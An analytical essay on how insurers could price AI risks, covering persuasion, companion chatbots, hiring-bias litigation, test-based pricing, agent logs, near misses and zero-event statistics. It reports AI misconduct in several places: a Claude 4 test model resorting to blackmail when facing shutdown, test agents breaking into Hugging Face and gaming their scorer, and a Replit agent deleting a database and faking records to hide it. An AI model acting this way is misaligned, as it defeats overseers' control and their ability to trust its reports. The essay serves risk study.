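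AI may also make public information less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that argued for the theory substantially raised belief in it, although later corrections reversed the effect.

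If chatbots misinform many people, the harm also reaches people who never used one, for example through lower vaccination rates or a badly informed vote. American federal courts normally turn away plaintiffs whose grievance the whole public shares, so nobody has a loss to claim. One precaution is to tell the model to give only accurate information, which made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues. An insurer would save no money by requiring this instruction, because it would not have paid for the harm anyway.

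### Companion chatbots

Many people are already exposed to the risk of emotional reliance on AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

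Kirk and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with the same 2,028 adults. They altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and participants talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness, out of 100, when conversations ended. They also enjoyed the conversations less as the weeks passed. At first they rated the model 11 points more engaging than people with the colder versions did, but the gap shrank to 4 points.

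People became more attached to something they enjoyed less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. The study found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. But six points of sadness is much less serious than an injury that a court would compensate.

Longer use may do more damage. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations are small. The researchers measured both chatbot use and time with people in the second survey, so loneliness could have driven people to the chatbot. The 63% who dropped out may also have differed from those who stayed.

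Some evidence suggests that the harm from AI companions may be small. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit that found five of six companion apps using manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These messages kept people talking longer. A regulator might object to them, but a user who stays for another ten minutes loses only that time.

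Lawsuits over companion chatbots concern the few users who died or were badly hurt. An insurer that learned only from those cases could improve how a chatbot handles talk of suicide, but would have no reason to look at users' gradual withdrawal from friends.

### Asbestos and air pollution

An insurer that judged asbestos makers by their liability claims in 1960 would have considered them low-risk. Asbestos diseases often take between 20 and 50 years to appear, and American courts didn't open the way to large-scale claims against manufacturers until 1973. By the end of 2002, according to researchers at RAND, about 730,000 Americans had made claims, costing around $70 billion. Many of these claims fell on liability policies that insurers had sold decades earlier, at prices that didn't account for asbestos. The claims came too late for insurers to protect the workers who had breathed in the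 dust.

Asbestos harms eventually became claims because victims could connect them to a cause. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, has few other causes, and work records show who handled asbestos. Many courts also counted the filing deadline from when a victim learned of the disease. But a rejected job applicant in the United States generally has only 180 or 300 days to complain to the federal regulator, so someone who discovers ten years later that a hiring tool was biased will usually be too late.

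Insurers have also changed their policies since then. A claims-made policy sold today, such as Testudo's for AI, would not pay for a claim made in 2050. If harms emerge slowly, the insurer will have even less reason to care about them, and its customers may find that their policies exclude AI by the time claims arrive.

The Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found a death rate 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. On that estimate, pollution accounts for about a fifth of deaths in the dirtiest city (0.26 / 1.26), but doctors could not identify which ones. A family that sued would have had to show that pollution more likely than not caused their relative's death.

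Few of these deaths therefore led to claims, and by 1986 American insurers had excluded most pollution from standard liability policies anyway. Regulators acted without claims data. The Environmental Protection Agency relied partly on the Six Cities study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

Persuasion by chatbots and dependence on them look more like air pollution than asbestos, because their effects are small, common and mixed with many other causes. Biased hiring is in between. Bias may explain as small a share of rejections as pollution does of illnesses, but the vendor has a record of every applicant and score, so a court could in principle identify everyone affected.

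### Whether the law can turn small harms into claims

Trout writes that the scope of liability determines how far insurers can act as regulators, because they mostly cover harm that their customers must pay others for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI harms are hard to trace to design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. On this view, premiums can't reflect diffuse harms, and insurers won't learn to prevent them. But if insurers prove good at reducing some harm, Trout counts that as a reason to make developers more liable for it.

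The opposing argument is that lawmakers have already made small harms expensive. A class action combines thousands of claims that nobody would bring alone. Statutory damages let plaintiffs collect a sum fixed by law without proving what they lost. Regulators can impose fines without waiting for a victim.

The best test is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any other injury. Suppose a factory negligently makes 10,000 workers clock in by fingerprint without written consent. Each has lost almost nothing, but together they can demand $10 million. A class action of that size is worth a lawyer's time and far exceeds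 any normal deductible.

Lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy law are strong evidence that legislation can turn a nearly invisible harm into insurance claims. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such suit, over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon sued under the law, even though the salon's policy never mentioned biometrics.

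Biometric claims are weak evidence that insurers learn to prevent harm once claims arrive. Many insurers responded by excluding such claims from coverage. The obvious precaution, a consent form, came straight from the statute, so nobody needed loss data to discover it. Insurers learned from the claims how much missing consent would cost, but the legislature had set that amount. Consent forms also don't stop a company's software from misidentifying people.

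That price also changed, even for the same fingerprint scans. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers. The legislature changed the law in 2024 to allow one payment per person, which would reduce White Castle's total to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

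Fines have had less effect so far. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day per violation of its law on hiring tools, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But Bommasani and colleagues point to research showing that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's guidance also doesn't distinguish between pooled and position-level results, so a tool like pymetrics' could pass the required audit. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the federal job discrimination regulator had brought no suit of its own over an employer's use of AI. Even large fines might not lead to insurance claims, since many places forbid insurance against them.

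### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday tests whether a class action can work without a fixed sum for each victim. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. On 16 May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the standard at this first stage is lenient and that courts examine the evidence much more closely later.

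Few of the people who joined the case could have known from a rejection that they had anything to complain about, but the order solved that problem. The court authorised a notice to people who might be affected, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026). More than 15,000 people joined.

Tracing the harm to AI is proving harder. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing it. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Applicants described the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the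 data from Workday didn't include it. Workday also says that employers made all the decisions.

These are a defendant's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until 9 March 2027. If she accepts them, the 15,000 would have to sue one by one, and most would probably give up. If she rejects them, Workday could face a very large claim, and other applicants' lawyers would have a model to copy. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

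More than three years after Mobley sued, the case has produced no settlement or verdict for insurers to learn from. If Workday does pay, a liability insurer may record thousands of rejections as a single claim, for an amount that depends on what the lawyers could prove. The case supports the view that group lawsuits can expose hidden harms, but it hasn't yet shown that these lawsuits can put a dollar value on them.

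An insurer could now require employers to log which applicants each AI feature scored and to compare the results for each position. If employers had done this, both sides of the suit would know far more about who was harmed. An insurer would have a reason to ask for this before the judge rules, because a customer that finds and fixes a bias early is less likely to face a suit of this size.

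## Tests, usage logs and near misses as substitutes for losses

An employer that logs every applicant its software scores can find a biased tool before anyone sues. Boiler inspectors similarly recorded far more dangerous defects than there were explosions. AI insurers have three possible equivalents of those defect records: errors in tests before release, logs of systems in use, and near misses.

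Tests, unlike the boiler files, come with an exact denominator. But an insurer pays for losses, and most errors never become one.

### From an error rate to a cost

Suppose a company's AI system handles 1 million transactions a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong. Staff or customers catch most of the errors, but 2% go uncaught and do harm, at an average cost of $5,000:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000

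The insurer should expect 20 losses a year, costing an average of 10 cents per transaction. The table lists a possible source for each number. The range for the error rate is a 95% confidence interval that covers only chance variation in the test. The ranges for the last two inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Origin | Range | Yearly cost over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1 million | Usage logs | Almost exact | $100,000 |
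| Error rate | 0.1% | 10 errors in 10,000 test cases | 0.05% to 0.18% | $48,000 to $184,000 |
| Errors uncaught and harmful | 2% | Assumption | 0.5% to 8% | $25,000 to $400,000 |
| Cost of each | $5,000 | Claims for similar human errors | $2,000 to $15,000 | $40,000 to $300,000 |

A test ten times as long would narrow the estimated error rate to between about 0.08% and 0.12%. It would not help estimate the 2% figure, which is the least reliable number in the calculation and depends more on the company's staff than on the model.

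That number is also hard to measure directly. Only 20 transactions in a million are both wrong and harmful, so an auditor who rechecked 50,000 at random would find one on average. Planting known errors in a copy of the workflow would be cheaper. If staff missed 20 of 1,000, the insurer could estimate that they miss between about 1.2% and 3.1% of errors, though it would still have to estimate how many of the missed errors do harm.

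### Whether test results predict losses

Zhu concedes that developers' evaluations are not actuarial loss experience, but argues that they show how losses could arise. His example is Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which described the model using blackmail in a constrained test where it faced shutdown. An insurer can't estimate loss frequency from this test, because the testers designed the situation and nobody knows how often similar situations occur in ordinary use. The insurer can still ask whether a customer's agent can send emails without approval.

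The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re is more negative, saying in a quote published by Insurance Thought Leadership that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose." Global Reinsurance reports that most of these methods score a model's capability on fixed tasks, so they measure performance more than failure. The Insurance Thought Leadership article adds that its author has seen no public demonstration of every step linking test results to the frequency and severity of losses.

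Zillow's house-pricing algorithm worked in testing but then lost $300 million in market conditions outside its training data, according to a panellist quoted in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026). A larger test drawn from the same data would have made Zillow more confident in the algorithm without reducing the risk of such a loss.

These criticisms seem decisive against using a general benchmark score as a claim frequency. They are weaker against a test of the customer's own system on its own kind of work, with its own safeguards switched on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 blueprint for AI insurance, relies on tests of that sort. It separates performance evaluations, which estimate how often a system fails in normal conditions, from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail. Its schematic price is:

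Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the expected loss, $100,000 in the example. Suppose the insurer takes off 10% for a well-designed system, adds 20% for a risky sector, adds 25% for accumulation and wants a 10% profit margin. The premium is then $150,000.

The formula is a sensible checklist, but two of its inputs need care. A performance evaluation already reflects the system's safeguards, so an insurer that gives a further discount for the same safeguards counts them twice. Red teaming can establish only a lower bound on worst-case severity, though the blueprint relies on it for an upper bound. If testers extract 10,000 customer records, the worst case is at least that bad, but they may have failed to get more because they ran out of time or ideas.

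Tests have a great advantage over claims when the risk changes quickly, because an insurer can rerun a test the week a new model arrives, while claims on the old model may still be coming in two years later. The blueprint suggests repeating tests quarterly.

Insurance Thought Leadership argues that test data are not independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. This applies to AIUC, which both certifies and insures AI systems and whose staff led work on the blueprint. The blueprint answers that an insurer at least loses money if its tests are lax, whereas an ordinary auditor has much less at stake. That argument is convincing for tests the insurer uses to set its own prices, but less so for a certificate it also sells to reassure the insured company's customers.

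Outsiders may not be able to test the most capable models. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Pocock raises this problem about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations.

Insurers can avoid estimating the harm from each error by insuring the error rate. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re has covered model drift, the decline of a model's performance over time, since 2018. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch recommend similar guarantees, which pay when accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. A policy might pay $100,000 if the error rate in the example rose above 0.2%. The insurer would then need to estimate only the chance of that happening, and monitoring can help. The customer takes on basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match its loss. The error rate could exceed 0.2% without costing the customer anything, or stay at 0.1% while one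 error cost it $2 million.

### What usage logs add

Usage logs contain the exposure data that public incident databases lack, meaning a record of how much a system is used. Schneider and Szpruch suggest premiums that rise with each decision or each request to a model.

According to the blueprint, model providers could give insurers usage figures and also report which model version a customer runs, whether its content filter is on, how often an agent moves money or changes an outside system, and whether required human approvals take place. Some of this information bears on the 2% in the worked example. For example, if staff approve 99.9% of an agent's proposals within two seconds, they are probably not catching many mistakes.

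But logs record what a system did, not whether it was right. The blueprint warns that an agent can appear healthy while producing plausible but wrong results. A log of the Air Canada chatbot's conversation with Jake Moffatt would have contained a fluent answer and a working link. Someone had to compare the answer with the airline's policy to find the mistake.

Customers and insurers also have reasons not to share logs. Customers fear that an insurer will use the logs to dispute a claim. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, insurers worry about being sued if they find a weakness and do nothing about it.

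### Pricing an agent from its log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses an agent's log to price each task. Its software sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing and deleting. It then scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly a log would tie a loss to the agent. The irreversibility score multiplies the rest and is zero for reading a file, so that action scores zero overall however sensitive the file is.

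The method then combines the average action score, with a weight of 60%, and the score of the worst actions, with a weight of 40%, into a risk score *R* for the whole task. A standard curve converts this into a probability of failure:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

Finally, it multiplies this probability by the likely cost to that customer, after allowing for the deductible, the policy limit and the difficulty of proving that the agent was responsible.

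In the paper's worked case, an agent repairs some software and then changes a company's live database. The repair scores 0.081, the database change scores 0.621, and the agent's other eight actions score zero. These scores give an *R* of 0.290 and a failure probability of 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Loadings, mostly for extreme losses, bring the premium to $12,324, which is 42% of the amount at stake and more than most companies would pay for a routine job.

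The price is also sensitive to how many of the worst actions are counted. The case bases 40% of the score on the single worst action, but the paper's general loss model uses the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. Averaging those two would lower the failure probability to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

Across 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer, a flat price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while the log-based price differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial firms were subsidized by up to $55,000. If the low-risk customers left, the flat price would have to rise.

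However, the simulator gave each task a true failure probability and then generated the task's log features from that probability, with a little random noise. The $569 error therefore shows that the method can recover a pattern built into the simulated logs, but not that real logs contain the same pattern.

The score was much less informative on real logs. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, it had an AUC of 0.637, which means it would rank a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of log reached only 0.676, so a better formula might not help much. In customer service, failed tasks can even score as less risky than successful ones, because an agent may fail by doing too little.

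The paper also tested when a person should step in. On 1,000 real coding logs, reviewing the 18.8% of tasks where review seemed worth its cost reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,069. Stepping in whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool interrupted 25.7% of tasks and left that average at $5,018. The actions were real, but the paper's rules assigned the dollar losses, so the comparison is better evidence of which review policy is more efficient than of how much money a company would save.

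An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but was checking suggested answers and could have been swayed by them. In the reviewed audit, the reasoning behind the loss was rated fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The dollar scale is based on 31 public cases.

The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It presents its results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as final rates, and confines the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. Only 41 of the 1,000 real logs fell into its financial category, where potential losses are largest. It also finds that even an insurer with accurate prices needs a substantial loading for extreme losses to stay solvent. An insurer could reasonably use the method today to decide which actions need approval, and replace the assumed costs with actual ones as claims arrive.

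### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

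According to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models or data.

Hugging Face suffered a loss, since it had to investigate and respond to an intrusion. The event was also a near miss, because 700 agents with other aims could have done far more damage. An insurer's claims file would probably record only a modest cyber claim and leave out the near miss, which is the more interesting part.

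An insurer can infer little about frequency from one such break-in, because a single event is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same exposure. But one event can still discredit a very low estimate. Suppose one underwriter expected such a break-in once in 1,000 developer-years, another expected it once in 10, and the industry has had 10 developer-years of comparable testing. The event is about 37 times as likely under the second estimate, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now be about 97% confident in the second.

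The number of agents adds almost no information to this estimate. The agents shared a message board and a test, so an insurer should count one containment failure, not 700.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If so, an insurer relying on public disclosures would have seen about a third of them. It would also need to know how many tests were run and roughly how serious each incident was. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. An insurer has a simpler remedy than a state does, because it can decline to offer cover until OpenAI shows it the full list of incidents.

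OpenAI argues that California's lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* supports this, reporting that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A widespread problem may help OpenAI's public defence, but it should worry an insurer that covers several developers, because their agents may share the same fault.

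The cause of an incident like this matters more to an insurer than the number of incidents. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt describes a long joint effort to trick the software that scored it. If the agents were mainly trying to get the answers, protecting those answers better might have prevented the attack. If they would do as much to raise any kind of score, an agent that a company rewards for closing sales or cutting costs could behave the same way. METR wants developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, including how training produced the behaviour.

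Insurers will learn little about severity from the lawsuit itself. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, and if it counted one for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. California law also forbids insurers from paying penalties or restitution in unfair-competition suits brought by the attorney general, so even a large award might never become an insurance claim.

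### How aviation and nuclear power use near misses

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

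The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

Because reporting is voluntary, NASA cautions against using the reports to measure how common a problem is. Lukasz Szpruch, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, argued on Buckley's panel for standardised AI reporting similar to aviation's. He wants reports to include the controls in place and how the system had been tested, which would make them much more useful to underwriters than a description of the harm alone.

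It would be easier to copy the format of the pilots' reporting scheme than the protection it gives those who report. OpenAI's acknowledgement of more than 80 incidents is now part of a case against it, which will probably make other developers wary of disclosing their own. A scheme like the one proposed for NIST would need to offer developers protection comparable to the pilots' waiver, without letting them use a report to escape responsibility for serious harm.

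The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and attaches a probability to each near miss. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how likely damage to the reactor core was in events at nuclear plants, given what had already gone wrong. For example, a plant might lose outside power and one of its two backup generators might fail to start. If the other generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the crew then had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage would be 1 in 1,000.

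The commission calls an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission estimated the probability in that case at about 6 in 1,000.

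Adding up these probabilities gives a rough accident rate even when no accident has happened. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 50 events with a 1 in 100,000 chance each of leading to an accident, ten with a 1 in 10,000 chance each and one with a 6 in 1,000 chance. They add up to 0.0075 expected accidents, or one in about 133,000 reactor-years. The worst event contributes 80% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to it.

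AI insurers can't yet do the same for the Hugging Face break-in. Nuclear engineers have a model of each plant, with failure rates for its pumps, valves and generators. For an AI developer, an analyst would have to list the safeguards that could still have stopped the agents from causing a disaster, then guess how likely each was to fail. If each of 80 incidents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.0008. At 1 in 1,000 each, it would be 0.08. Nobody has the data to choose between those figures, but recording which safeguards remained would be a useful start.

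### When small failures warn of large ones

Using a fixed ratio would avoid that work. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, proposed the most famous one in 1931. He estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that fewer small accidents would mean proportionately fewer serious ones.

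Later researchers could not check Heinrich's figures because his original records were unavailable. The ratio also varies with the hazard, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to kill someone than a slip on a wet floor. More importantly, small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Better handrails and safety boots reduce injuries, but they don't prevent that kind of accident. An independent panel found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

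An AI insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose a company cuts its chatbot's wrong refund quotes from 300 a month to 30 by checking each answer against its published terms. An insurer that assumed a fixed ratio of minor errors to catastrophes would conclude that the company's risk of a catastrophic AI failure had also fallen by 90%. But if the main catastrophic risk is an agent wiping the company's customer records, checking refund quotes wouldn't reduce it.

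Minor failures can tell us about major ones when both have the same cause and differ mainly in circumstances. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators misled by their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at 9% power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later the same type of fault and the same mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was at almost full power.

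One practical test of whether a small failure is informative about a large one is whether the same precaution would prevent both. An agent that ignores an instruction to leave some test files alone may cause no loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a Replit coding agent that ignored an instruction to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. A technical block on changing files would have stopped both, so an insurer should treat the harmless case as a warning about the expensive one. By the same test, agents that cheat on an evaluation inside a sealed environment are more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in than any number of wrong refund quotes, provided investigators can establish that the same training led to both the cheating and the break-in.

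## What the absence of an AI catastrophe can and cannot show

Near misses like the Hugging Face break-in are evidence about the risk of catastrophic AI failures, and so is the fact that none has happened yet. Enough years without a catastrophe would eventually justify a low premium, but there have been far too few so far.

A catastrophic loss here means, roughly following California's SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single failure or misuse of a frontier model. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an insurer paying for one, and such a large event would be hard to keep quiet. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI. The catastrophes they name, such as an AI-triggered financial meltdown or a collapse of infrastructure, are all hypothetical. Anthropic's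 $1.5 billion copyright settlement doesn't count, because it did not arise from the failure or misuse of a model.

### The rule of three

Suppose every developer has the same chance *p* of a catastrophe each year, and each developer's year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* developer-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

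(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

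For example, five frontier AI developers operating for four years without a catastrophe give 20 developer-years of data. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on each developer's annual risk at 15%, and the exact formula puts it at 14%. At 14% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe across the five would be 53% a year. The absence of a catastrophe can't by itself rule out a risk that high at 95% confidence, though hardly anyone believes the risk has been so large.

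To show that catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 developer-years, the industry would need about 30,000 developer-years without one, which would take five developers 6,000 years.

The record also provides very little evidence for distinguishing between lower rates. Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe have an 82% chance of occurring if the true annual rate is 1 in 100, and a 99.8% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 55%. By contrast, the single break-in at Hugging Face moved a similar comparison to 97%.

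### A best guess from no events

An insurer needs a best estimate to set a price, and 14% is an upper bound. The observed rate is zero, but no insurer would provide cover for free. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. When n is 20 developer-years, this gives 2%. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, the expected loss would be $20 million a year at that rate and $140 million at the upper bound.

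The formula uses only the number of trials, so it would give 2% for any event that had not happened in 20 years. It can also make a lucky run look like a fall in risk. In an example from Quigley and colleagues, a hospital has an estimated two complications in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then has a radiologist check an x-ray each time, and the next 125 insertions go well. The formula gives a new rate of 0.32%, which Quigley and colleagues take as a sign that the risk has fallen. But even if the radiologist made no difference, there would be about a 61% chance of 125 insertions without a complication. An insurer would make the same mistake if it cut a developer's premium because the first year with a new safeguard passed without a loss.

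### How much comes from the prior

Bayesian methods make the role of judgment easier to see. An analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates, and updates it with the data. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Using it is like having already seen *a* catastrophes in *a + b* developer-years. After *n* more developer-years without one, the average estimate of the rate is:

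a / (a + b + n)

Suppose one underwriter claims to know nothing and uses a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Another expects one catastrophe in 1,000 developer-years and uses a Beta(1, 999) prior.

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 999) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before the data | 50% | 0.100% |
| Average estimate after 20 clean developer-years | 4.5% | 0.098% |
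| 95% upper bound after the data | 13.3% | 0.29% |
| Expected yearly cost of $1 billion of cover | $45 million | $0.98 million |

After seeing the same evidence, the two underwriters set prices that differ by a factor of 46. The evidence hardly changed the second underwriter's estimate. It changed the first underwriter's estimate a great deal only because that underwriter had started out thinking there was an even chance that the rate was above 50% a year.

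Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to such "noninformative" priors for this reason. They also show that these priors give different results. Another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), would give an average of 2.4% and an upper bound of 9.0% here. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common noninformative priors agree with the rule of three. An insurer who wants a neutral prior therefore still has to judge which one to use.

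Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on everything the analyst knows. In one of their examples, radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions, which is 12 times the known rate for the old agent. A prior based on the old agent lowers the bound to 0.11%. Using such a prior seems sensible for a similar drug, but frontier AI has no older version with a known rate of catastrophe.

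They also warn that a number that looks cautious can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was estimated with the rule of three, and 5.3% with the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

Something similar could happen in insurance. Suppose no developer has had a catastrophe, but an insurer assumes a rate of 14% per developer-year to be safe. Developers then add a safeguard, and the next 20 developer-years also pass without a catastrophe. The insurer will think there was only a 5% chance of this without the safeguard and conclude that the safeguard works, even though the record was just as clean before developers added it.

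### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls this target reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. However, it is difficult to show that software meets the target.

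*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose only 3.7-fold.

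Some engineers hoped to get around the limit with redundancy. Three teams would write separate versions of a program, and the system would use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testing for very rare joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

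An AI developer's safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose a filter, a monitoring system and a human reviewer each miss one dangerous action in 100. Together they would miss one in a million, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. An action that looks harmless enough to pass the filter is probably more likely to get past the reviewer.

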